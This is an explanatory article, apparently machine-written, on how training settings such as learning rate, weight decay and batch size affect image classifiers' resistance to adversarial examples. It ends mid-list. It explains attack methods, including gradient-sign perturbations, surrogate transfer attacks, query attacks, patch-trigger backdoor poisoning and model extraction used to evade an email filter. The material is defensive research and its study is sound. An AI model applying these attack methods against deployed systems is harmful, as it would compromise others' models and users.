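# Security engineering of machine-learning model configuration and adversarial robustness

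## What is a model's configuration, and what attacks does it bear on?

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers. Most of these are weights, or parameters, which are set by training. An algorithm compares the model's answers on example data with the right answers and adjusts the weights until the answers improve. Other numbers, called hyperparameters, must be chosen by an engineer or a search program before training starts. They include the size of each adjustment and how many examples the algorithm looks at before making one. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers make models fail and how to build models that resist them. Hyperparameters matter to this field because settings that people choose for accuracy also affect how easily an attacker can fool, corrupt or copy the model.

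### Weights and settings

Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, treat a learning algorithm $A$ as a function of two inputs, the training data $\mathcal{D}$ and a list of hyperparameters $c$, with a model $h$ as its output:

$$h = A(\mathcal{D}, c)$$

Training on the same data with a different $c$ generally produces a different model. Entries in $c$ can be continuous, like the learning rate, whole numbers, like the number of layers in a neural network, or choices from a fixed set of options. A few apply only when another entry has a suitable value (a four-layer network has no fifth layer whose width could be set). The training configuration is broader than $c$ and covers every choice that determines a training run, including the architecture, optimiser, schedule, data split and stopping rule.

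Letting training choose the hyperparameters can defeat their purpose, as an example from Franceschi and colleagues shows. Many algorithms add a penalty for large weights, and the strength of the penalty is a hyperparameter. Because the penalty only adds to the quantity that training minimises, training would set the strength as low as possible, whatever the data, and the penalty would do nothing. Engineers therefore train several models under different settings and compare them, usually by prediction error, on validation data that was not used in training. The choice of settings can matter as much as the type of model. In one comparison cited in their survey, a carefully tuned logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, judged the sentiment of product reviews with 91.56% accuracy, against 91.58% for one of the neural networks in the comparison.

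A few settings recur in the security literature. The values here, except the last, are the defaults from *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, in which Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes.

| Setting | What it controls | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (η) | Size of each change to the weights | 0.1 |
| Weight decay (λ) | Pull of every weight towards zero | 0.0005 |
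| Momentum (μ) | How much of the previous step carries over | 0.9 |
| Batch size (B) | Number of examples averaged per step | 128 |
| Epochs | Passes through the training data | up to 200 |
| Architecture | Kind and arrangement of layers | ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network |
| Number of trees | Size of a random forest | 100 |

The number of trees is a setting for random forests, another family of models. A random forest fits many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the input, on different samples of the data and averages their predictions. The figure of 100 is the default in the documentation for *sklearn.ensemble.RandomForestClassifier*, part of the popular software library scikit-learn. A default is part of a model's configuration even if nobody chose it. Before version 0.22 the default was 10, so users who had never changed the setting got forests with ten times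 as many trees after upgrading.

### One step of training

Neural networks mostly learn by some variety of stochastic gradient descent. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that is high when the model's answer is bad. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises, and the algorithm moves the weight the other way. "Stochastic" refers to the random batch of examples behind each step. With momentum and weight decay, Zimmer and Karame write step $t$ as follows:

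$$g_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \lambda\theta_t$$

$$v_t = g_t + \mu v_{t-1}$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta v_t$$

The weights are $\theta_t$ before the step and $\theta_{t+1}$ after it. $F_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for the $i$-th example $x_i$ in the batch, $y_i$ is the right answer, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. $g_t$ is that gradient averaged over the $B$ examples in the batch, plus the weight decay term $\lambda\theta_t$, a small multiple of the weights. The velocity $v_t$ combines $g_t$ with a fraction $\mu$ of the old velocity, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step.

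Suppose a model has a single weight, now at 2.0, and a batch of two examples gives gradients of 0.5 and 0.3. The previous velocity is 0.2, and the other settings are those in the table. The average gradient is 0.4. Weight decay adds 0.0005 × 2.0 = 0.001, so $g_t$ = 0.401. Momentum adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so $v_t$ = 0.581. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves by 0.1 × 0.581 = 0.0581, from 2.0 to 1.9419. With a learning rate of 0.001, it would have moved to 1.999419.

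Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero by a small amount at each step, and the effect accumulates over many steps. Zimmer and Karame keep a fifth of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for validation, which leaves 40,000 for training. That gives 313 batches of 128 per epoch, and more than 60,000 steps in a full run of 200 epochs. With batches of 2,048, an epoch has only 20 steps. Momentum affects the size of each step. If the gradient stayed the same for a long time, the velocity would build up to $g/(1-\mu)$, ten times the gradient at $\mu$ = 0.9, so one needs to know the momentum to interpret the learning rate.

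Interpreting either also requires knowing the software. The documentation for *SGD* in PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, gives the same update but lists a default learning rate of 0.001, with no momentum or weight decay. According to the documentation, some other frameworks multiply the gradient by the learning rate before adding it to the velocity. The two versions produce different updates once the learning rate changes during training, as it does under most schedules.

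### Attacks, by the stage they strike

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a catalogue of attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates attacks on training from attacks on a model already in use.

The best-known attack on a model in use is the adversarial example, an input that somebody has altered slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. Making one is a lot like training run backwards. Training holds the data fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss; the attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

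$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})$$

A one-step attack moves every pixel of the image $x$ up or down by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, whichever direction raises the loss. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) report in *SoK*, an early survey of the field, that a near-state-of-the-art classifier of handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images produced this way. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times and bring the image back within the permitted change whenever it goes outside.

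All of this requires the gradient, which the attacker needs the model's weights to compute. An attacker who has the weights and full knowledge of the rest of the system can mount a white-box attack. An attacker without the weights has two main options. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, called a surrogate, computes adversarial examples on it, and tries them on the target. This works surprisingly often, because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target itself, observes either its scores for each class or only its final answer, and keeps the changes to the input that help. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

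Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts part of the training data or the training process to change what the model learns. Some poisoning aims to degrade the model for everyone. For example, spammers have sent Gmail millions of emails to throw off its spam filter. Other poisoning plants a backdoor. The attacker might add a small patch to some of the training images and relabel them "speed limit". The model then learns to answer "speed limit" whenever the patch appears, but behaves normally on images without it. The taxonomy also covers suppliers who tamper with the training code or the hyperparameters, and rates this as hard to defend against.

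There is a hard limit to how well any configuration can protect against poisoning in general. Papernot and colleagues cite a theorem by Michael Kearns and a co-author that a learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ against a worst-case attacker only if the corrupted share of the training data is at most $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$. For 10% error, that is about 9% of the data. The theorem applies to every learning algorithm, whatever its settings. Real attackers often control far less of the data than that, so settings can still matter.

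The remaining concern is theft. In model extraction, an attacker queries a model until they have enough information to build an exact or close copy. They may also want the training settings. The copy is often a step toward another goal. Researchers who wanted to get past the security firm Proofpoint's email protection first trained a model to imitate it, then used what they learned from the imitation against the real system.

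### Measuring resistance

To compare models, researchers have to agree on how much an attacker may change an input. For images, the common limit is $\varepsilon$ = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually rescales these to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 (about 0.03) means eight levels of brightness. The limit normally applies to each value separately (the $l_\infty$ norm), with no cap on how many values change. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. The attacker may shift all 3,072 values, so that a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a person would hardly notice the difference.

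The limit is a laboratory convention that criminals don't have to follow. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial ones, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring rather than with gradient-based methods.

Once a limit is set, there are three numbers to report. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit. The attack success rate is one minus the robust accuracy. Zimmer and Karame trained a single ResNet-18 at the default learning rate of 0.1 and attacked 1,000 test images within a limit of 8/255. Clean accuracy was 95%, but robust accuracy was 26% under a query attack with 500 queries per image, so the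 attack succeeded 74% of the time. Under a transfer attack built on ten surrogates, robust accuracy was 0%.

Definitions of robust accuracy vary a little between papers. The formula in Zimmer and Karame counts an image as surviving if the attack leaves the prediction unchanged, right or wrong. Stricter definitions also require the prediction to be correct. The gap is small for a model with 95% clean accuracy but widens as clean accuracy falls. A model that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 image would score 100% on the looser definition with a clean accuracy of 10%, so robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the definition used and the model's clean accuracy.

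### Robust against whom?

That ResNet-18 was not robust at all against an attacker with ten surrogates, but with the same weights it withstood an attacker with 500 queries about 26% of the time. This is why security engineers start from a threat model, a statement of who may attack, what they know, what they can do and what they want. Papernot and colleagues point out more generally that any system's security has meaning only relative to the adversary it is supposed to withstand. For the query attack, the threat model would be roughly an outsider who does not know the weights or the training data, can submit each image up to 500 times and see the model's scores, may change every colour value by up to 8/255, and aims to cause any wrong answer. The 26% figure applies only under this threat model.

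The clause about knowledge causes the most trouble. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it, but many published defences were tested only against attackers who did not. Vassilev and colleagues report that Florian Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack for each of 13 defences and got around all of them. In the NIST taxonomy, a white-box attacker knows the hyperparameters along with everything else, so a defence that consists of a choice of hyperparameters should be tested against that attacker too.

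### Why configuration interests security engineers

Most defences add computation or components. Adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples generated during training, adds a lot of computation, up to 40 hours of graphics-processor time per model in the versions that Zimmer and Karame compared with their own approach. Other defences put a filter in front of the model or a second model beside it, and each new component needs maintenance and can fail. Every model already has a learning rate, and changing it means editing a number and training again, with no new part in the deployed system. If the change also makes attacks harder, it provides protection with little extra work, though it may reduce clean accuracy. Zimmer and Karame found large effects, but the learning rates that help against transfer attacks tend to hurt against query attacks.

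People mostly choose hyperparameters for reasons other than robustness. Google's guide to tuning neural networks, for example, recommends the batch size that minimises training time. This is sensible for reducing training time, but it doesn't take into account how batch size affects an attacker. The search method that Franceschi and colleagues describe could include robustness, because it works with any score computed from a trained model, or several at once, including robust accuracy under a specified attack.

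## How do ordinary training settings change resistance to adversarial examples?

The fullest measurements come from Zimmer and Karame, whose paper appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. In their explanation, a lower learning rate lets training settle where the loss curves sharply as the weights change, and the resulting model tends to have a loss that also curves sharply as the input changes. This lets a query attacker succeed with a smaller change to the image, but it hinders a transfer attacker, whose examples come from a smoother surrogate and work less well on the less smooth target. Researchers have proved some of these links for simplified cases and measured others on a handful of networks.

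### Learning rate and sharpness

Near a minimum, the loss rises steeply as the weights change in some directions and hardly at all in others. Sharpness is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.

With a single weight $w$ and a loss of $\frac{1}{2}aw^2$, the curvature is $a$ and the gradient is $aw$, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ turns $w$ into $(1-\eta a)w$. If $a$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the factor $1-\eta a$ is below −1, so every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two directions, whose curvatures are 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09,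 the factor in the steep direction is 1 − 0.09 × 20 = −0.8, and the oscillation dies out. At 0.11 it is −1.2, and the weights diverge. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent provably cannot stay in a valley whose curvature is greater than $2/\eta$.

Cohen and colleagues found that the same threshold, $2/\eta$, also applies to neural networks, whose loss is not quadratic. They trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, and found that the sharpness rose to $2/\eta$, then hovered at or just above it. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold was 200. Once the sharpness crossed it, the weights began to oscillate as they would on a quadratic, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. The loss then continued to fall unevenly, rather than diverging, while the sharpness stayed near 200. In another run, they cut the learning rate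 from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through, and the sharpness immediately began climbing again, because lowering the learning rate raises the limit on sharpness.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, proved that the final sharpness ends up close to $2/\eta$ for a simple function built to behave this way, but nobody has proved it for realistic networks. A network may also never reach this ceiling. When Cohen and colleagues trained an image network called a VGG with steps so small that the ceiling did not limit sharpness, its sharpness peaked at about 2,228. At a learning rate of 0.0001 the ceiling would be 20,000, so for a network like that one, the last few reductions in the learning rate would raise a ceiling that already had no effect. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, sharpness also tends to drop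 at the end of training.

Practically everyone trains on small batches, and there the sharpness does not settle at $2/\eta$. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a related quantity that does. They call it batch sharpness:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_B\left[\nabla \mathcal{L}_B^\top H_B \nabla \mathcal{L}_B\right]}{\mathbb{E}_B\left[\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_B\|^2\right]}$$

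Here $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the loss on a random batch $B$, $H_B$ is the Hessian of that loss, and $\mathbb{E}_B$ is the average over batches. The ratio is the typical curvature along the direction of the algorithm's next step. In the paper's experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10 and a house-number photograph dataset, the ratio stayed around $2/\eta$ regardless of batch size. The ordinary sharpness settled below that level, and was lower for smaller batches.

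In everyday training, the learning rate does not determine the exact sharpness, but larger learning rates still lead to lower sharpness. *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* (2018) reported that stochastic gradient descent visits flatter regions when the learning rate is larger or the batch is smaller. In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) trained a VGG on CIFAR-10 at many learning rates, with batch sizes from 100 to 5,000, and found that larger learning rates gave lower sharpness at every batch size.

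### From weights to inputs

An attacker changes the input, and sharpness is about the weights. There is a reason to expect the two to be connected. The first layer of a network multiplies inputs by weights, so a small change to the pixels can have the same effect on the later layers as a small change to the first layer's weights. If the loss barely reacts to the one, it should barely react to the other. Zimmer and Karame write the connection as a rough proportionality, where $\sigma$ stands for the largest eigenvalue:

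$$\sigma(\nabla_\theta^2 \mathcal{L}) \sim \sigma(\nabla_x^2 \mathcal{L})$$

In one test, researchers computed the curvature with respect to the input for 100 CIFAR-10 images, using models trained at different learning rates. Curvature tended to be higher in models trained at lower learning rates.

The proportionality can't be a general law, though. Kaur and colleagues recall an earlier construction for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by 1,000 and dividing those in the next layer by 1,000 leaves the network's function unchanged. Its resistance to every attack therefore stays the same, but this kind of rescaling can make its sharpness arbitrarily large. Kaur and colleagues add that training would be unlikely to produce such lopsided weights. The proportionality may well hold among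 models that people actually train, in which case it is a regularity observed on 100 images.

### Curvature and the query attacker

To fool the model, an attacker has to raise the loss on an image up to the level at which the model's answer becomes wrong. Call the required rise $c$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\sigma$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the image, and $u$ the direction of that greatest curvature. Zimmer and Karame take from earlier work the following limits on the size of the smallest change $\delta$ that succeeds:

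$$\frac{c}{\|g\|} - 2\sigma\frac{c^2}{\|g\|^3} \;\le\; \|\delta\| \;\le\; \frac{c}{g^\top u}$$

The first term on the left, $c/\|g\|$, is the distance the attacker would need to gain a height $c$ on a straight slope of steepness $\|g\|$. The second term allows for a slope that gets steeper on the way up.

If $c = 1$ and $\|g\| = 10$, the lower limit is 0.1 − 0.002 = 0.098 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06 at $\sigma = 20$. The distance within which the image is guaranteed to be safe shrinks by more than a third. At $\sigma = 50$ the limit is zero, so it no longer guarantees any safe distance.

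The inequality holds when the loss is close to quadratic around the image. Zimmer and Karame conclude from it that less smooth models are easier to attack with queries, but the inequality alone does not show this. A smaller lower bound on $\|\delta\|$ does not mean that $\|\delta\|$ is smaller, and the upper bound does not contain $\sigma$. The lower bound is also rather pessimistic. If the loss is exactly quadratic and curves most along the gradient, the attacker has to solve $10\delta + \frac{1}{2}\sigma\delta^2 = 1$. The solution is 0.0995 for $\sigma = 1$ and 0.0916 for $\sigma = 20$, a drop of about 8%. Doubling the steepness $\|g\|$ would cut the distance roughly in half. In this example, the size of the gradient matters much more than the curvature, so the effect of a training setting that changed both would be hard to explain by curvature alone.

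A query attack can also fail on an image that has an adversarial example, because the attacker has a limited number of queries and may run out before finding it.

### Curvature and the transfer attacker

For transfer attacks, Zimmer and Karame adapt a bound from earlier work. Let $F$ be the surrogate and $G$ the target. An attack transfers if both models classify the original image correctly and both get the altered one wrong. The probability of this is at most

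$$\frac{\xi_F}{D_F} + \frac{\xi_G}{D_G}, \qquad D_G = \min \mathcal{L}_G - \varepsilon B_G\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \sigma_G\,\varepsilon^2$$

and $D_F$ has the same form with the surrogate's values. $\xi$ is a model's average loss on ordinary data. $\min\mathcal{L}_G$ is the lowest loss that the target gives to any wrong label, which is high if the model firmly rejects wrong answers. $B_G$ is the largest size of its gradient, $\varepsilon$ is the size of the permitted change, and $\sigma_G$ is the largest curvature. $S$ is the gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients on the same image, taken at its highest over all images. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

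Zimmer and Karame state as a proposition that this bound falls as the target becomes less smooth. As printed, however, the formula gives a larger bound, because a larger $\sigma_G$ reduces $D_G$, which is the divisor. Their argument holds only if gradient similarity also falls enough to offset this increase.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $B_G = 10$. If $S$ drops from 0.25 to 0, the square root drops from 0.791 to 0.707, which adds 0.083 to $D_G$. Each unit increase in the curvature $\sigma_G$ subtracts 0.01 from $D_G$, so an increase of a little over 8 cancels the gain.

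Zimmer and Karame measured the similarity between the gradients of a surrogate trained at the default learning rate of 0.1 and those of targets trained at various rates, using all 10,000 test images. The median similarity was about 0.25 when the target's learning rate was high and approached 0 when it was low. This is good evidence that the surrogate and target have different weak spots when the target is trained at a low rate. But the bound contains the highest similarity over all images, and a fall in the median does not show that the highest value falls too.

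The bound also covers only small changes, measured by Euclidean length. In the experiments, the attacker may shift each of 3,072 colour values by up to 8/255, which can add up to a length of 1.74. With $B_G = 10$, the formula would apply to a change of that length only if the model gave every wrong label a loss of about 30 or more, meaning a probability below one in ten trillion. I would therefore not treat the proposition as proof that lowering the learning rate protects a model.

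### Changing one setting at a time

Most of the evidence comes from experiments. Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, changing one of four settings at a time and leaving the other three at their defaults. They averaged each result over three runs.

The transfer attack uses ten surrogate models with various architectures and default settings. It searches for input changes that keep the loss high over a broad region for the group as a whole. An attacker could also train surrogates with the defender's settings, but the experiments did not test this. The query attack uses Square Attack, which adds square patches of colour at random and keeps the ones that help, until it has used its 500 queries.

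For a single model, the results include these:

| Setting changed | Value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (learning-rate sweep) | default | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Weight decay | 0.000004 | 87% | 41% | 26% |
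| Weight decay | 0.01 | 79% | 11% | 16% |
| Momentum | 0.8 | 95% | 0% | 28% |
| Momentum | 0.99 | 84% | 4% | 17% |
| Batch size | 32 | 94% | 0% | 36% |
| Batch size | 2,048 | 91% | 27% | 28% |

Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raises transfer robustness from zero to 48%, but it halves query robustness and lowers clean accuracy by 12 points. The first tenfold cut adds only one point of transfer robustness. Most of the gain comes below 0.004, where clean accuracy is already falling. No model in the four sweeps had both clean accuracy above 91% and transfer robustness above 12%.

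Losing accuracy is evidently not enough by itself to make a model resist transfer. Very strong weight decay and very high momentum also lowered accuracy a lot, but the table shows little transfer robustness for them, 11% and 4% respectively. This is some evidence for Zimmer and Karame's explanation over the alternative that the low-learning-rate models resist transfer simply because they are worse models and make different mistakes from the surrogates.

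The query results are noisier. Each of the four sweeps includes the default configuration, and its query robustness was 26%, 28%, 29% and 34%, a spread of eight points between nominally identical set-ups. The fall from 26% to 13% at the lowest learning rate still looks real, but the apparent benefit of small batches could be chance. Weight decay is an exception to the trade-off. Cutting it to 0.000004 raised transfer robustness to 41% with no visible loss of query robustness. The 41% figure is unstable, though, since half as much weight decay gave 27% and twice as much gave 18%.

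### Ensembles, split data and the headline figures

In their abstract, Zimmer and Karame report larger numbers, saying that lowering the learning rate improves robustness to transfer attacks "by up to 64%" and raising it improves robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. Both figures are percentage-point differences between extreme settings for a group of three models, each trained on a separate third of the data.

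In that group, transfer robustness rose 64 points, from 2% at a learning rate of 0.4 to 66% at 0.001, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 83%. Query robustness rose 28 points, from 20% at a learning rate of 0.0001 to 48% at 0.1. But 0.1 is the default, and higher rates made query robustness slightly worse. An engineer who already uses the default therefore can't gain those 28 points, but could lose them by lowering the rate to 0.0001.

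Using several models is itself a configuration choice, and Zimmer and Karame tried two ways of doing it. A deep ensemble trains every member on the full data from a different random start. In what they call distributed learning, every member gets its own share of the data. Either way, the system averages the members' raw scores before choosing a class. At the default settings, with an even split, the results were as follows:

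| Arrangement | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, query |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Seven models, full data each | 96% | 0% | 40% |
| Three models, a third of the data each | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| Five models, a fifth each | 89% | 45% | 45% |
| Seven models, a seventh each | 86% | 63% | 41% |

A deep ensemble helps against query-based attacks but not transfer attacks, because its members learned from the same images with the same settings, so examples that fool the surrogates fool all of them. Splitting the training data among seven members helps against both, and the resulting ensemble beats the single model with the lowest learning rate on all three measures. Zimmer and Karame attribute this to the variety among members, which makes it harder for one altered image to fool enough of them. However, clean accuracy is nine points lower than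 with one model, because each member sees fewer than 6,000 images, and every prediction requires running seven models.

Splitting the data unevenly, so that members saw different mixtures of classes, raised transfer robustness from 7% to 21% but lowered query robustness from 48% to 42%. These results are for three members at the default learning rate.

Results on a second architecture, MobileNetV2, show that transfer robustness and query robustness can improve together. With five members and an uneven split, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.02 raised transfer robustness from 12% to 54% and query robustness from 34% to 42%, while clean accuracy fell by four points. Query robustness declined only at lower learning rates, reaching 16% at 0.0002.

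### ImageNet

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so Zimmer and Karame repeated the learning-rate sweep on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million full-sized photographs. They trained for 90 epochs with the schedule that PyTorch's developers recommend.

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69% | 11% | 34% |
| 0.01 | 65% | 14% | 30% |
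| 0.002 | 56% | 21% | 23% |
| 0.001 | 47% | 20% | 12% |

The direction is the same as on CIFAR-10, and Zimmer and Karame present the result as confirmation. Going from 0.1 to 0.001 is a poor defence, however, because it gains nine points of robust accuracy against transfer attacks but loses 22 points of clean accuracy and 22 points of robust accuracy against query attacks. The nine-point gain may also be overstated, because their robust accuracy includes wrong predictions that the attack leaves unchanged, and at 47% clean accuracy more than half of the predictions are wrong before any attack.

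### Searching for a compromise

The settings interact, so changing one at a time could miss good combinations. Zimmer and Karame instead searched over all four at once with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with more than one goal. It starts with a population of configurations, trains and tests a model for each, and ranks them. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The algorithm favours configurations that no other dominates. Among those of equal rank, it prefers the ones whose results are least like the others', which keeps the population varied. It then combines and randomly alters the settings of the selected configurations to produce the next generation. With 20 configurations per generation and five generations, the search covered 100 configurations.

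The two goals were clean accuracy and the lower of the two robust accuracies. Using the lower figure stops a configuration from scoring well by resisting only one attacker. In the learning-rate sweep for a single model, a rate of 0.0001 gives 83% clean accuracy and 13% for the lower robust accuracy, while 0.001 gives 89% and 20%. Because 0.001 is better on both goals, the search would discard 0.0001 despite its excellent transfer robustness. The default rate of 0.1 gives 95% and 0%. Neither 0.1 nor 0.001 is better on both goals, so both could be on the Pareto frontier.

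From the results, Zimmer and Karame picked the most robust configuration that gave up no more than about five points of clean accuracy:

| Arrangement | Learning rate | Weight decay | Momentum | Batch size | Clean | Transfer | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.13 | 0.00002 | 0.87 | 1,024 | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Seven models, full data | 0.14 | 0.0001 | 0.80 | 1,024 | 90% | 47% | 46% |
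| Five models, even split | 0.0017 | 0.005 | 0.82 | 32 | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Three models, uneven split | 0.052 | 0.000003 | 0.91 | 32 | 90% | 51% | 47% |

For the single model, the settings chosen by the search improve on anything in the sweeps. They match the transfer robustness of the lowest learning rate and more than double its query robustness. The chosen learning rate is higher than the default, which is odd given the paper's main message. The gains come from low weight decay and a large batch. Earlier research that Zimmer and Karame cite links flatter minima to a high ratio of learning rate to batch size, and the search cut that ratio to about a sixth of its default value. "Use a low learning rate" is therefore a bad summary of their findings, because the effect of the learning rate depends on the other settings.

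The tuned settings also differ greatly between systems. The five-model settings use a learning rate about 75 times lower than the single-model settings, 240 times the weight decay and batches one thirty-second the size. For evenly split data, the search seems to have been hardly necessary, because seven models at the default settings reach 86%, 63% and 41%, within three points of the tuned group of five on every measure. Zimmer and Karame report larger gains because they compare each tuned system with the average over all their sweeps, including bad settings.

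They also compared the tuned systems with two established defences. One is JPEG compression, which re-compresses each image before classifying it and so removes some of the attacker's changes. The tuned single model beat it by 16 points against transfer attacks and tied with it against query attacks. The other defence, adversarial training, beat the tuned single model by 18 points against transfer attacks and by 38 against query attacks, though its clean accuracy was one point lower. Its lead averaged 21 points across all four arrangements and both attacks.

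Zimmer and Karame's case for tuning is therefore that it takes much less computation than adversarial training. Their recommended configurations needed 41 epochs on average, against 186 for the defaults. This comparison leaves out the search for those configurations. Trying a hundred candidates at about 41 epochs each would take about 4,100 epochs, or 22 training runs with the defaults, before counting the attacks on every candidate. A team that tunes its settings anyway could add robustness to its goals with fairly little extra computation, but a team that would search only for security should probably spend the time on adversarial training.

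### Earlier studies of ordinary training

Earlier researchers mostly used white-box attacks, so they could measure only one side of the trade-off. Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, varied the settings of LeNet, a small image network, on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. Their attack always succeeded, so they measured how much it had to change each image, using the Euclidean distance to the nearest altered version that the model classified as a chosen wrong digit.

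They also trained 100 copies of the same network to measure how much the distance varies by chance, a step many later studies skip. The average distance was 2.28, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 between copies, so even small effects of a setting would be detectable.

Input dropout, which blanks out a random share of the pixels during training, improved resistance the most. With half of the pixels blanked, the average distance rose to 2.63. It fell to 1.60 when the network's filters moved two pixels at a time instead of one. Larger batches lowered it slightly, and momentum made no significant difference. When Burkard and Lagesse combined the best value of each setting, they got 2.58, no better than input dropout alone. They concluded that settings affect resistance but are not a viable defence by themselves.

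The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, made a larger difference than they expected. Stochastic gradient descent, used in the control, gave 2.28, compared with 2.16 for Adam and 1.98 for RMSProp, two popular methods that adapt the step size for each weight. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, 2023) reports the same ordering and a much bigger gap, with similar clean accuracy. Ma's explanation starts from linear models, whose robustness to changes of a given Euclidean length is inversely proportional to the size of their weights. This agrees with the curvature bound above, which reduces to $c/\|g\|$ when there is no curvature. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent had smaller Lipschitz constants, meaning that their outputs can change less for a given change in the input.

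The evidence on optimisers is mixed. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found only small differences in robustness between normally trained CIFAR-10 models, and the ranking depended on the attack. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum produced the most robust model when the attack had a limit on the change to each colour value, but the least robust when the limit was on the Euclidean length of the whole change.

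Batch size bears most directly on the link between sharpness and robustness. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training*, Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2019) trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. When they raised the batch size and kept the learning rate fixed, sharpness rose and robustness to white-box attacks usually fell. When they raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, sharpness and robustness both stayed roughly level.

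Kamath and colleagues also found a counterexample, a small network on Fashion-MNIST that became both sharper and more robust to one-step and many-step attacks as the batch size grew. Reduced transfer cannot explain the added robustness, because the attacks were white-box. They concluded that sharpness alone does not account for robustness. Kaur and colleagues later complicated the other half of the result. In their experiments, sharpness did change when learning rate and batch size rose together, and it was lowest at the highest learning rate.

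When engineers increase the batch size to train faster, these studies suggest raising the learning rate too if direct attacks are the concern. In Zimmer and Karame's batch-size sweep, which kept the learning rate fixed, the largest batches raised transfer robustness by 27 points. Neither group measured whether any of that gain would remain after raising the learning rate in proportion.

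## How much does adversarial training depend on its own settings?

Adversarial training protected better than tuned ordinary training in Zimmer and Karame's comparison, but its results vary a lot with its settings. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the wrong weight decay lowered robust accuracy by about six points, and training for too long lowered it by about eight. Adding synthetic images to the training data raised it by about 17. The change in weight decay barely affected clean accuracy, so a team that measured only clean accuracy would not have noticed the drop in robust accuracy.

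### The training loop

Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst version of each training image that an attacker could make within a limit. Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed the usual formulation in 2017:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the change $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$ for any colour value, that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the defender's problem: choose weights that keep even this loss low on average. For the inner problem, training settles for an approximate answer from projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step version of the fast gradient sign method. For each batch, the loop runs as follows:

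1. Add a small random change $\delta$ to each image.
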